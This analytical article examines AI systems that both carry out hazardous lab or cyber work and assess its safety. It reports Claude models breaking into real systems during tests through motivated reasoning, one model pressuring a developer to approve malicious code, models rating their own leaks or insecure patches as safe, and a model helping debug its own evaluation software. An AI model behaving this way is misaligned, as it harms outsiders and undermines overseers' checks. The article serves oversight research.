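# Conflicts of interest when an AI system both performs and safety-assesses hazardous work

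## What it means for an AI system to do hazardous work and judge its safety

An AI system has a dual role when it both carries out hazardous work and judges whether that work is safe. The work may be altering microbes in a laboratory, attacking a computer network in a test or writing safety documents for a reactor. The producer is the system, person or organisation that proposes or does the work, and the assessor is the one that judges whether it is safe. When one system is both, its verdict on the work is a self-review.

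Scientists have always done some self-review, since the person who wants to run an experiment is usually the first to write down how dangerous it is. AI systems now do part of that scientist's job. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes Coscientist, which used the language model GPT-4 to design, run and improve chemical reactions on automated equipment, and BioMARS, a set of AI agents that write a cell-culture protocol, turn it into instructions for a two-armed robot, run it and detect procedural errors. AI may also have a role in safety review. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) discusses its use by researchers to draft biosafety applications and by committees to review them.

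Suppose a laboratory grows a harmless bacterium that makes a useful protein, and it asks an AI agent, meaning a model that can call software tools and operate equipment, to produce more of the protein. The agent proposes moving the gene into a different species of bacterium. Before anyone can start, the proposal must state a containment level, which is the combination of laboratory design and working practice that will protect the staff and the town outside from exposure. Levels run from 1, for microbes that do not normally make healthy people ill, to 4, a sealed suite for the deadliest viruses. Each step up adds expense and delay. So when the agent states the level, it makes a safety judgement that also helps determine how soon its own plan can go ahead.

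### Biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research

Biosafety deals with accidents and biosecurity with misuse. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as the practices, controls and containment that reduce unintentional exposure, contamination or release. It defines biosecurity as the protection of dangerous agents, and of critical materials and information about them, against theft, misuse and intentional release. Chan and colleagues also count the deliberate *creation* of a harmful agent as a biosecurity matter. That wording suits AI better, because a system that designs something new can cause a problem before there is any physical material to protect.

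In the protein case, the biosafety question is whether the new host could infect a technician, and the biosecurity question is whether the altered strain, or just the written plan, would help someone who wanted to do harm. One measure often helps with both. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that tracking dangerous materials lowers the risk of accidents as well as theft, and that near-miss reporting can expose work that breaks the rules. It argues that the AI debate has focused too much on deliberate misuse, and that AI will probably increase the volume and speed of biological work and bring in hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but have little safety capacity.

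Dual-use research is work with a legitimate purpose whose results could also do serious damage. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) instead uses the term "high-consequence research", because such work could lead to accidental release as well as malicious use. It also distinguishes a hazard, which is something that can cause harm, from a risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A dangerous microbe is always a hazard, but the risk depends on what people do with it and how they contain it.

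In July 2026, a new US policy replaced the 2024 policy on dual-use research and ended federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment. Research that only has the potential to do this can still receive federal funding after an outside review. The microbiologists' society ASM warned that the policy's broad categories will impede the country's response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota.

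The government describes the policy as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Anyone can check whether a microbe is on a list, but it takes judgement to decide whether an experiment has "the potential" to make a microbe more dangerous, which the policy defines as a likelihood that relevant experts would regard as non-trivial. This matters for self-review because the more a rule depends on judgement, the more its outcome depends on who applies it.

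### The five steps of hazardous work

Hazardous work of almost any kind goes through five steps:

1. Propose: the agent suggests the new host and writes the protocol.
2. Assess: someone identifies the hazards and picks the containment level.
3. Authorise: someone with the power to refuse gives permission.
4. Carry out: a person or a robot does the experiment.
5. Record: someone writes down what happened, including what went wrong.

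The last step matters even though it looks clerical, because later assessors work from the record. If the producer writes the only account and leaves out an accident, those assessors may never learn about it.

The US policy divides these steps among several parties. The lead scientist proposes the work, first determines whether it falls under the rules, and attests to the answer in writing. If it might, a review body at the institution, with at least five members free of conflicts of interest, joins the scientist in weighing risks and benefits. A separate third-party body then makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. The weak point is the scientist's initial self-review, because a mistaken "no" can keep a project away from the third-party body unless the institution or the agency notices. This is presumably why the third-party body may audit up to a quarter of the negative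 answers each year.

The policy does not ban purely computational design of biological agents unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules on dangerous research apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. An AI system can therefore propose many designs before formal assessment begins.

Laboratory AI systems tend to perform several of the five steps at once. BioMARS proposes a protocol, checks it and carries it out, although checking for procedural errors is much narrower than judging hazards. ORGANA, a laboratory robot that Hosseini and colleagues describe, takes the experiment's goals from a researcher, performs the experiment and compiles the report, which covers steps 4 and 5. Step 3 can disappear without either system having formal authority to approve anything. When software passes a protocol straight to a robot, nobody authorises the work separately,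 and any assessment serves as the permission. GovAI's proposal for automated laboratories addresses this gap by calling for containment standards with stop conditions, points at which an experiment must halt for review.

### Four degrees of overlap

"The AI checked its own work" can describe different arrangements, depending on what the assessor shares with the producer. Four degrees of sharing cover most cases.

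**Same context.** A model's context is the text it can see when it answers, including its own earlier turns. Here the agent that proposed the new host then states the containment level in the same session. Its arguments for the plan are still in its context, so any factual error in them becomes a premise of its safety assessment. The assessment is also subject to self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

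The laboratory opens a fresh session with the same model and pastes in only the proposal. This removes the earlier arguments but leaves the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, unchanged. If the model never learned that the new host can infect people with weak immune systems, that fact will be missing from the fresh session too.

**Same model family or vendor.** A different model from the same developer assesses the safety of the work. Its weights differ, but the developer probably trained both models on much of the same data with similar methods, so they will share some gaps.

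An assessor in the same organisation as the producer answers to the management that wants the protein, and that management also sets the assessor's budget and deadline. This holds even if the assessor is an unrelated model or an experienced human safety officer, and even if its knowledge is entirely separate from the producer's.

The first three of these degrees mainly concern shared errors, and the fourth concerns shared rewards and authority. Independence is the degree to which an assessor's errors, rewards and authority do not depend on the producer, and an arrangement can do well on one of those and badly on another. The safety officer has none of the agent's blind spots but has a boss who can overrule the assessment. A rival vendor's model has no stake in the first vendor's reputation but may have been trained on most of the same textbooks. Hosseini and colleagues raise a related worry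 that AI reviewers in biosafety might rate other automated systems too favourably, in which case even changing vendors would not be enough to make the review independent.

### Conflict of interest and the self-review threat

Medicine has a well-developed account of conflicts of interest because doctors and researchers often have financial ties to companies whose products they judge. An early landmark is *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, a 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew on that work in 2009. The committee's *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, published by the National Academies, treats a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will distort a judgement owed to a primary one.

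In the protein case, the primary interest is the safety of the technicians and the public, and the secondary interest is a higher yield. There is nothing wrong with wanting more protein, and the committee stresses that most secondary interests are legitimate and even desirable. They become a problem when they are given too much weight. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, and the committee does not claim that money corrupts more.

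Two parts of this account matter for AI. First, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it sways anyone, so identifying one is a judgement about the situation rather than anyone's character. Second, the conflict can influence people without their noticing, so a doctor's sincere denial that a consulting fee affected a prescription does not settle whether it did.

The committee gives reasons for not examining the motive or the decision itself. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a serious attempt would be slow and would invade people's privacy. Most people affected by a decision cannot evaluate it, and the experts who can may not manage it until after the damage. These reasons apply only partly to AI. Nobody can rerun a doctor's decision with the fee removed, but a tester can give a model the same proposal a thousand times, with and without indicating that the model wrote it,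 and count how often the verdict changes. Testers can therefore measure the distortion in an AI assessor in a way they cannot with a doctor, though this does not help a laboratory that needs a containment level the same afternoon.

The accounting term "self-review threat" fits the dual role more closely. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) lists it among five kinds of threat to an accountant's judgement, separately from the self-interest threat, which covers money and similar stakes. A self-review threat is the danger that accountants will fail to properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work, their own or a colleague's at the same firm, when they rely on it for a present task. IESBA's example is an accountant who does the feasibility study behind the purchase of a business and then determines how the books should treat the deal. Having done the study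 is enough to create the threat, even though no one has paid the accountant to get the treatment wrong.

According to IESBA, a self-review threat can also arise when an accountant uses technology that the accountant or the employer designed with their own expertise or judgement. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that writes its safety rules into an agent and then relies on the agent's safety assessment is partly reviewing itself. A July 2026 staff publication describes how emerging technologies may create or amplify such threats (IESBA, 2026), and one on artificial intelligence is to follow.

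The accountants' rules also distinguish two kinds of independence. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude that someone's judgement was compromised. When a threat to independence is too great, the accountant must remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work, and the rules do not include trying harder to be fair among these remedies.

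### Whether software can have a conflict of interest

An AI model appears to have no interests that could conflict, since it owns no shares, hopes for no promotion and loses nothing if a technician falls ill. The law gives this view some support. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, holds that the concept had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy long before medical writers tried to explain it. That meaning comes from fiduciary law, which requires someone, such as a trustee, to act for another's benefit. Such a duty cannot bind a model, so on the traditional reading any conflict belongs to the company that sells the model or the laboratory that runs it.

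An AI system's safety judgments can be distorted even if it has no motive to distort them. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the rule awards a point for a finished plan and nothing for a justified warning. Attempts in which the model pauses to ask for a higher containment level finish less often, so they score lower and become rarer. The trained model therefore leans towards judging work safe to proceed. Deployment can add to this bias. If customers abandon agents that keep interrupting them, vendors have a reason to ship agents that interrupt less.

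This answer is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't establish whether the model's safety judgments will be too lenient or too strict. A developer can also reward a model for refusing biology requests that look dangerous, and a model trained that way might assign baker's yeast to biosafety level 3. Rewards are a reason to look for bias, but its direction and size have to be measured in each system.

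The other answer is to replace "conflict of interest" with "lack of independence", which is more exact because it covers faults that have nothing to do with gain. For example, a fresh session reviewing the work may not know that the new host can cause infections. No reward pushed it towards the wrong answer, and changing the reward at the review stage would not correct the error, because the reviewer lacks the same knowledge as the producer. An analysis that looked only for interests would miss this fault.

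The older term, "conflict of interest", is still useful because it directs attention to who gains from a lenient verdict. Someone always does, since the laboratory gets its protein and the vendor keeps its customer. The medical definition requires a secondary interest somewhere in the circumstances, and these gains qualify, whatever one believes about the model. The sensible usage is therefore "conflict of interest" where rewards or gains push a verdict one way, and "lack of independence" for the wider condition that also includes shared mistakes. Rodwin's point still applies to responsibility. If the laboratory's agent understates a hazard, the people who built the agent and those who chose to rely on it must answer for it.

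### What a conflict does to a decision

A little arithmetic shows how a conflict changes what gets through. Suppose a piece of work brings a benefit B, and with probability p it also causes a harm H, on the same scale. The expected net value is B − pH. A neutral assessor approves when this is above zero, that is, when

p < B/H.

Now suppose the assessor gets credit for only a share b of the benefit and answers for only a share h of the harm. From where it stands the work is worth bB − phH, and it approves when

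p < bB/(hH).

The second threshold is the first one multiplied by b/h, so only that ratio matters. An assessor with one per cent of the benefit and one per cent of the harm decides exactly as a neutral one would. An unequal stake distorts the decision, and hazardous work tends to produce one because the benefit goes to the people doing the work, while much of the harm would fall on outsiders.

If B = 1 and H = 1000, the neutral threshold is 0.001, or one chance in a thousand. A producer that receives the whole benefit (b = 1) and is held responsible for a tenth of the harm (h = 0.1) has a threshold of 0.01, ten times as high. An assessor with the reverse stake, which takes the full blame for accidents (h = 1) and a tenth of the credit for discoveries (b = 0.1), has a threshold of 0.0001.

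| Assessor | b | h | Threshold | Verdict at p = 0.0005 | Verdict at p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | approve | reject |
| Keeps the benefit, escapes most of the harm | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | approve | approve |
| Takes the blame, gets little credit | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 | reject | reject |

At p = 0.005, the work has an expected value of 1 − 5 = −4 for everyone together, but the producer approves it because its own expected value is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. Such errors raise the miss rate, the share of hazardous cases that an assessor passes as safe. The blame-averse assessor makes the opposite error when it rejects work at p = 0.0005, which has an expected value of +0.5. This raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that an assessor flags as hazardous. All three assessors agree when the danger is very small or very large, so a conflict of interest does harm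 only when the danger is between those extremes.

This calculation is an illustration. Nobody has measured b and h for a laboratory agent, real harms have no set value like the 1000 used here, and the calculation assumes that the assessor knows p.

To see why that last assumption matters, suppose the assessor has a perfectly balanced stake but underestimates the probability by a factor k, so that it believes p/k when the true value is p. It approves when p/k < B/H, or equivalently when p < kB/H. With k = 10, the threshold is again 0.01. An honest assessor that thinks the danger is ten times smaller than it is will therefore approve the same projects as a well-informed assessor that answers for only a tenth of the harm. The first case is an example of the accountants' self-review threat and the second of their self-interest threat, and we cannot tell the two apart from a list of approvals.

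The remedies differ, though, because holding the producer responsible for the full harm returns h to 1 but does not change k. If the agent believes the new bacterium is harmless, no penalty for a bad outcome will make it specify a higher containment level. Only an assessor that knows something the agent does not can get that level raised.

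## Safety checks built into the system that does the work

Automated laboratories already contain checks that use information the planning agent lacks, such as whether a sample is inside the instrument about to measure it. These checks prevent many mistakes, but whether they also prevent hazardous work depends on what information each one receives and what it tests.

### AutoDNA

AutoDNA is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment. *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网), describes separate agents that search the literature, manage reagents, design the procedure, write code for the instruments, run the hardware and suggest hypotheses. A central planner decides which agents to call. Together they can run more than 20 types of instrument.

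The system reads the manuals and reduces each instrument to a few basic services, so the agents do not control each machine in detail. A pipetting robot, for example, offers only "transfer" and "mix". One agent combines these services into a program, then checks its own code for errors and fixes them, which is a narrow kind of self-review.

The program runs in a simulated laboratory before the real one. The simulation tracks liquid volumes and checks labware positions and instrument settings. In one experiment, it exposed code that would have taken a fluorescence reading before the sample container was in the instrument. It checks whether the sample is there regardless of how confident the agent is in its code. This makes the simulation somewhat more independent than a second opinion from the same model, though it can only catch the kinds of mistake its builders thought to model.

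The longest demonstration stored data in DNA. AutoDNA encoded a digital file, made and sequenced 78 strands of DNA, and recovered the file exactly. The whole cycle took 11,382 hardware operations, according to 江 (2026) in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a China Science Daily report. It lasted about 203.5 hours, an average of almost one operation a minute, during which people mostly cleared away waste and topped up supplies when the system prompted them. Nobody could sensibly approve each operation, so any human approval would have to apply to the whole plan or to chosen stopping points.

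The simulation tests only whether the procedure will run. Liquid volumes and labware positions cannot be used to determine whether a DNA sequence is harmless, who asked for it or what they want it for. They are also no guide to the risk of accidents. In the earlier example of the protein-making bacterium, a simulation like this could confirm that the robot would put the right amount of culture in the right place, but not that the containment level was high enough.

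In a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the paper, James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, wrote, "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Operational safety covers errors in carrying out an experiment, such as the missing sample. Screening for misuse requires a separate assessment of the proposed work, which Zou wants done before the experiment begins. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, builds on Zou's distinction and adds controls on who can use the laboratory and records of who authorised each experiment.

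Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, made a broader criticism to *Nature* reporter Heidi Ledford. "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop," he said. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human-authorisation steps and the ability to monitor and pause experiments. Chen thereby concedes most of the point, because the authorisation steps would restore the separate permission that disappears when software passes a protocol straight to a robot. The people who refilled the reagents during the storage run did not provide that permission, since they were following the system's prompts and had no reason to ask whether the experiment should continue.

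It is less clear how much a single approval at the start would cover. When AutoDNA improved a method for making DNA, it chose which buffers, additives, concentrations and reaction times to try, and nobody had to define the full range of options beforehand. The search succeeded, reaching an average yield per step of 97.8%, about as good as human experts had achieved. But an approval given before such a search covers a goal and a starting point, and someone would have to decide how far the system may stray before it needs a new approval. The scheduling software raises a smaller version of this problem. It can switch from a busy instrument to another with the same function and adjust the control code, and a check made on the original code may not hold for the new version.

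None of this made the demonstrations dangerous, since they involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. Turner also points out that they do not show that a novice could use AutoDNA for dangerous biology. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The biosecurity gap would matter more if the team achieves its aim of offering "science as a service", because the laboratory might then not know the person making the request. Zou also warns that without standard interfaces between agents and instruments, every autonomous laboratory could need custom engineering. Safety checks would presumably have to be custom-built too, and good results from one laboratory's check would be weak evidence about another's.

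### The OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave their AI much less freedom. They used the language model GPT-5 to find cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture containing the contents of broken-up cells rather than in living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports testing more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates and cutting the cost of producing one fluorescent test protein by 40%.

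In the lab that Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, GPT-5 described each proposed plate in a data file. Before anything ran, a validation program tested the file against rules that Ginkgo's staff had written. The rules covered the layout of the plate, the number of repeats and controls, which reagents were available and how much of each the design could use. The researchers say they deliberately kept GPT-5 from writing the instructions for the instruments, which Ginkgo's staff wrote instead.

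Limiting GPT-5 to a list of reagents is a stronger safeguard than it looks, even though its purpose was to make sure the robots could do what the model proposed. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new reagents, but it could not use one until a person had bought it and added it to the list. That person had a chance to notice a hazardous material but no documented duty to look for one. The paper's stated reasons for adding a reagent are that it might lower the cost and that it was for sale.

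#### What got through

The team found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed for the six main rounds, after running them. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the required volume of a basic ingredient to make room for other reagents, and the total exceeded the limit. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. The team added a rule to prevent the first error from happening again.

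When GPT-5 received new reagents, "it tried to squeeze in as many as it possibly could," Yunxin Joy Jiao, who led OpenAI's side of the work, recalled in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The goal was cheaper protein, and more ingredients meant more chances of finding it, but the volume was fixed. The model need not have been devious, because optimising for a target tends to exploit whatever the rules don't forbid. The same could happen with a rule whose purpose is safety.

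The program's miss rate can't be calculated from the two flawed plates in 480 (about 0.4%), because the 480 leave out the designs that the program stopped. Smith and colleagues generated twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail validation, but they do not report how many failed or why. If the program passed two flawed designs and stopped 98, it missed 2% of them, but if it passed two and stopped eight, it missed 20%. Since none of the flaws was hazardous, neither figure would measure how often the program would pass dangerous work.

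Of the two plates, the one containing only sugars made no protein, so the team could see the flaw in the results. GPT-5 also helped identify a problem early on, when it criticised the large variation between repeats of the same recipe in its notebook entries. Ginkgo's staff changed some of the reagent stocks, and the variation fell. A system that reviews its own work can be quite good at finding faults that keep it from reaching its goal. But a biological hazard may not lower the yield, in which case the results would not reveal it.

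In the opposite case, a fault makes the results look better. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, had autonomously made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) recounts that *Nature* later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. These researchers had no stake in the number of discoveries.

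#### An AI critic inside the loop

In its first three rounds, the OpenAI–Ginkgo laboratory used a second language model as a reviewer. Acting as a senior scientist, the model criticised each design that had passed validation, and the team used its scores to choose which designs to run. The best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs continued to fall in two later rounds without scoring. Smith and colleagues could not establish whether the reviewer helped. It judged scientific merit, which may be harder or easier to judge than danger, but the result is still a reason not to assume that an AI reviewer's scores add information.

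From the fourth round on, GPT-5 also had access to the validation program, which was a sensible way to help it write valid designs. Giving similar access to a safety check would be riskier, because a system that can read the check's rules can adjust a design until it passes without making it any safer.

#### Who assessed the safety of the work

The companies' documents do not identify anyone who assessed the biosafety or biosecurity of these experiments. The main text of the paper lists who wrote the software, prepared the reagents, loaded the machines and monitored them remotely, but it does not list anyone as responsible for a safety review. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty said that humans set the "experimental guardrails" up front, but she said this while discussing the choice of scientific problem and what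 the model could vary.

In one paragraph near the end of its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that a model able to improve laboratory protocols may have implications for biosecurity. It says it assesses and mitigates these through its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI is therefore the assessor of a model it built and was demonstrating. Its assessment also covers what GPT-5 could help people do in general, rather than the risks of the particular batch of experiments in Boston.

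The omission may well be innocent, since the work used an extract of a common laboratory bacterium to make a standard test protein, and Ginkgo may have covered it under routine procedures that nobody thought worth describing. But a reader cannot tell, which is a drawback in a paper that presents the set-up as a model for much wider use. All the authors were current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the study.

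### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Laboratory materials are physically present whatever the agent believes. In a cybersecurity test, however, the same action can be a harmless exercise or a crime depending on whether the target is real, and in 2026 several AI models misjudged whether it was.

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a machine on a network and retrieve hidden data. The model normally works inside a closed simulation. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that in three such tests Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

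Some confusion is understandable, because the people in charge had given Claude false information and a good simulation is supposed to look real. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that in these three incidents and a fourth found later, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

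The neutral threshold from the previous section, B/H, shows why "it's probably a simulation" was a poor reason to continue. If breaking into a stranger's computers does a thousand times as much harm as finishing the exercise does good, a model that is 99% sure it is in a simulation should still stop, because a 1% chance of a real victim is ten times the threshold. Suppose that training has rewarded the model for captured flags and hardly penalised it for harm to outsiders. Its share of the harm, h, is then close to zero, so its own threshold, bB/(hH), can rise above 1. If it does, no evidence about the target would make the model stop. Nobody has shown that Claude's decisions follow this formula, and a model that was too confident that it was in a simulation could behave the same way.

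#### The developer's changing diagnosis

Anthropic then had to judge its own product's behaviour, and its judgement changed. In July it described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", attributing them more to the set-up than to the model. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test environment.) *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, from noze, contrasts that description with the September assessment.

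The revision had begun by August 31, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company still blamed poor operational security, but it also blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task and their motivated reasoning, which means reaching whatever conclusion lets the work continue. Motivated reasoning is very close to the medical definition of a conflict of interest. Here the flag is the secondary interest, and the judgement it distorts is "this isn't real".

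The sequence can support opposite readings. Anthropic's first diagnosis was more favorable to the model, as one would expect from a company with a commercial interest in it. But it published the less flattering diagnosis within six weeks, so its interest clearly did not determine the result. Anthropic also says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and an early account written in a hurry is likely to contain ordinary mistakes.

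Finding the incidents involved another layer of self-review. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the models might have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that did have internet access, and that set included the fourth incident. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, so preparing for outside review helped before METR had reviewed anything.

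Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude reviewed. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

No human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, and using Claude was far better than not looking. But this meant that a model from the same family as the ones under investigation decided which conduct was serious. If Claude tends to excuse the reasoning that led to the break-ins, it may do so as a reviewer too. Claude found all four known cases, which is some evidence against this, but a reviewer that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen, assuming the detections are independent. Planting a few hundred realistic cases among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of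 the miss rate.

#### When the internet connection was intentional

A false instruction about internet access cannot explain a separate incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a capture-the-flag test. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI had switched to testing without internet access by the time Anthropic published its assessment in October.

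In both sets of incidents, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, which is standard for tests of what a model can do. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. They reveal more about the models' own judgement, because it was one of the few remaining checks on their work.

AISI published its own report alongside Anthropic's, a rare case of a developer and an outside assessor examining the same conduct. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. Improvements from training should carry over to real work, but good behaviour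 that depends on recognising a test might not. In the earlier incidents, however, believing they were only being tested seems to have made the models more reckless.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own evaluation software

A model can also work on the safety tests themselves. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested the model, that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it. They also used the model to help analyse results.

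Anthropic acknowledged in the card that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures it. The company accepted this risk because it was reasonably confident that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous and consistent goals of that kind.

This is partly circular, because confidence in the model comes partly from tests, and the model had worked on some of the testing software. Anthropic could also draw on how the model behaved elsewhere, and staff can inspect changes to code. But inspection is one of the first things to suffer when people are short of time, and a shortage of time was the reason for using the model.

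The objection also focuses on sabotage, but an honest mistake could do similar damage. For example, a test might contain 100 dangerous tasks, with extra safeguards required if the model can solve at least 50. A model that can solve 55 would score 45 if a broken tool spoiled ten of those tasks. If the model is also debugging the test and overlooks the broken tool, it makes itself look safer without any motive to do so. People would probably look for the fault if the model scored low on a benchmark of useful skills, because a low score there is bad for sales. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is good news, so it gets less scrutiny.

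Later events weakened one part of Anthropic's case for accepting the risk. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. The first search missed this fourth cybersecurity incident, and Anthropic did not identify it until August. The company therefore already had a record of the break-in when it vouched for the model in February, but the observations behind its confidence were missing this important information. The incident was reckless rather than deceptive, so it does not show that Opus 4.6 tampered with any test or had hidden goals.

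## How accurately a model judges work it has just done

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same actions with and without signs that the models had taken them. In tests covering code, simulated office work and exam questions, the models often gave more lenient ratings when the actions appeared to be their own.

The study gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The newest models are from August 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for those now in use.

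### The self-attribution experiments

The researchers used three formats. In the baseline, a user opens a new conversation, pastes in the action and asks for a rating. In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces both the action and the rating in a single response, as a laboratory agent might when it proposes a new bacterium and states its containment level.

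The clearest result comes from code, because tests can show whether a model's judgment was right. Researchers had models write patches (proposed changes) for faults in real software, choosing faults that a weaker model had failed to fix so that many patches would be plausible but broken. They ran the official tests to see which patches worked. Each model then scored its own patches for correctness.

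The study summarises these scores with a measure called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one working patch and one broken patch at random. The AUROC is the probability that the model gave the working patch the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(working > broken) + ½ P(working = broken).

When GPT-5 judged its own patches in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99, where 0.5 is random scoring and 1 is perfect ranking. Its AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means GPT-5 misranked about one pair in 100 in a new conversation, and about eight and eleven in the other two formats, respectively.

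The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its scores for broken patches, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch, more than its scores for working ones. If it had added a point to every score, the order of the patches would have stayed the same, and so would the AUROC.

A second experiment tested safety more directly. The researchers planted comments in the code, disguised as maintainers' notes, to lead models to write insecure patches. They kept only the insecure patches and asked the model that wrote each one whether to approve it. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely. Since the set contained no safe patches, every approval was a miss, and the experiment could not measure how often a model would wrongly block a safe patch.

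In a simulated office, a model with access to company email could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the leak in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found a smaller change when models rated clicking on a phishing link as 20% less risky after they had just been made to click it. A laboratory could add a safety margin to allow for a rating that is 20% too low, but no sensible margin would be large enough to correct a 0 for an action the model would otherwise rate 9.

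Telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference to how it scored the patch. In new conversations, the researchers attributed the same insecure patches to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average scores usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these versions. The large shifts occurred when the patch appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation. Moving a proposal to a new conversation would therefore remove most of this bias, while removing the author's name would do little.

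When Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of code, more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either. The bias weakened in some cases, possibly because a long stretch of reasoning makes the original action look less like something the model has just produced.

Nobody knows exactly what causes the bias. People tend to rate an option more highly once they have chosen it, and the researchers tested models for the same pattern using multiple-choice questions. Each model rated all the options, picked one and rated them all again, and the ratings of the chosen option rose. The set included 1,000 questions with no right answer, so knowledge could not have guided the choice on those. Developers train models to behave as consistent agents, and standing by earlier choices may be a side effect. The bias could arise this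 way without a model having any plan to protect itself, and the researchers think it very unlikely that the models they tested had one.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers often test a safety monitor on a fixed set of examples that other people or models produced earlier. This is convenient because every monitor is tested on the same cases, but it can remove the condition that triggers the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. GPT-5 also scored 0.99 on its own patches in a new conversation. AUROC dropped only when the model had written the patch and the patch appeared in its own turn, which suggests that models recognise their own work in some way.

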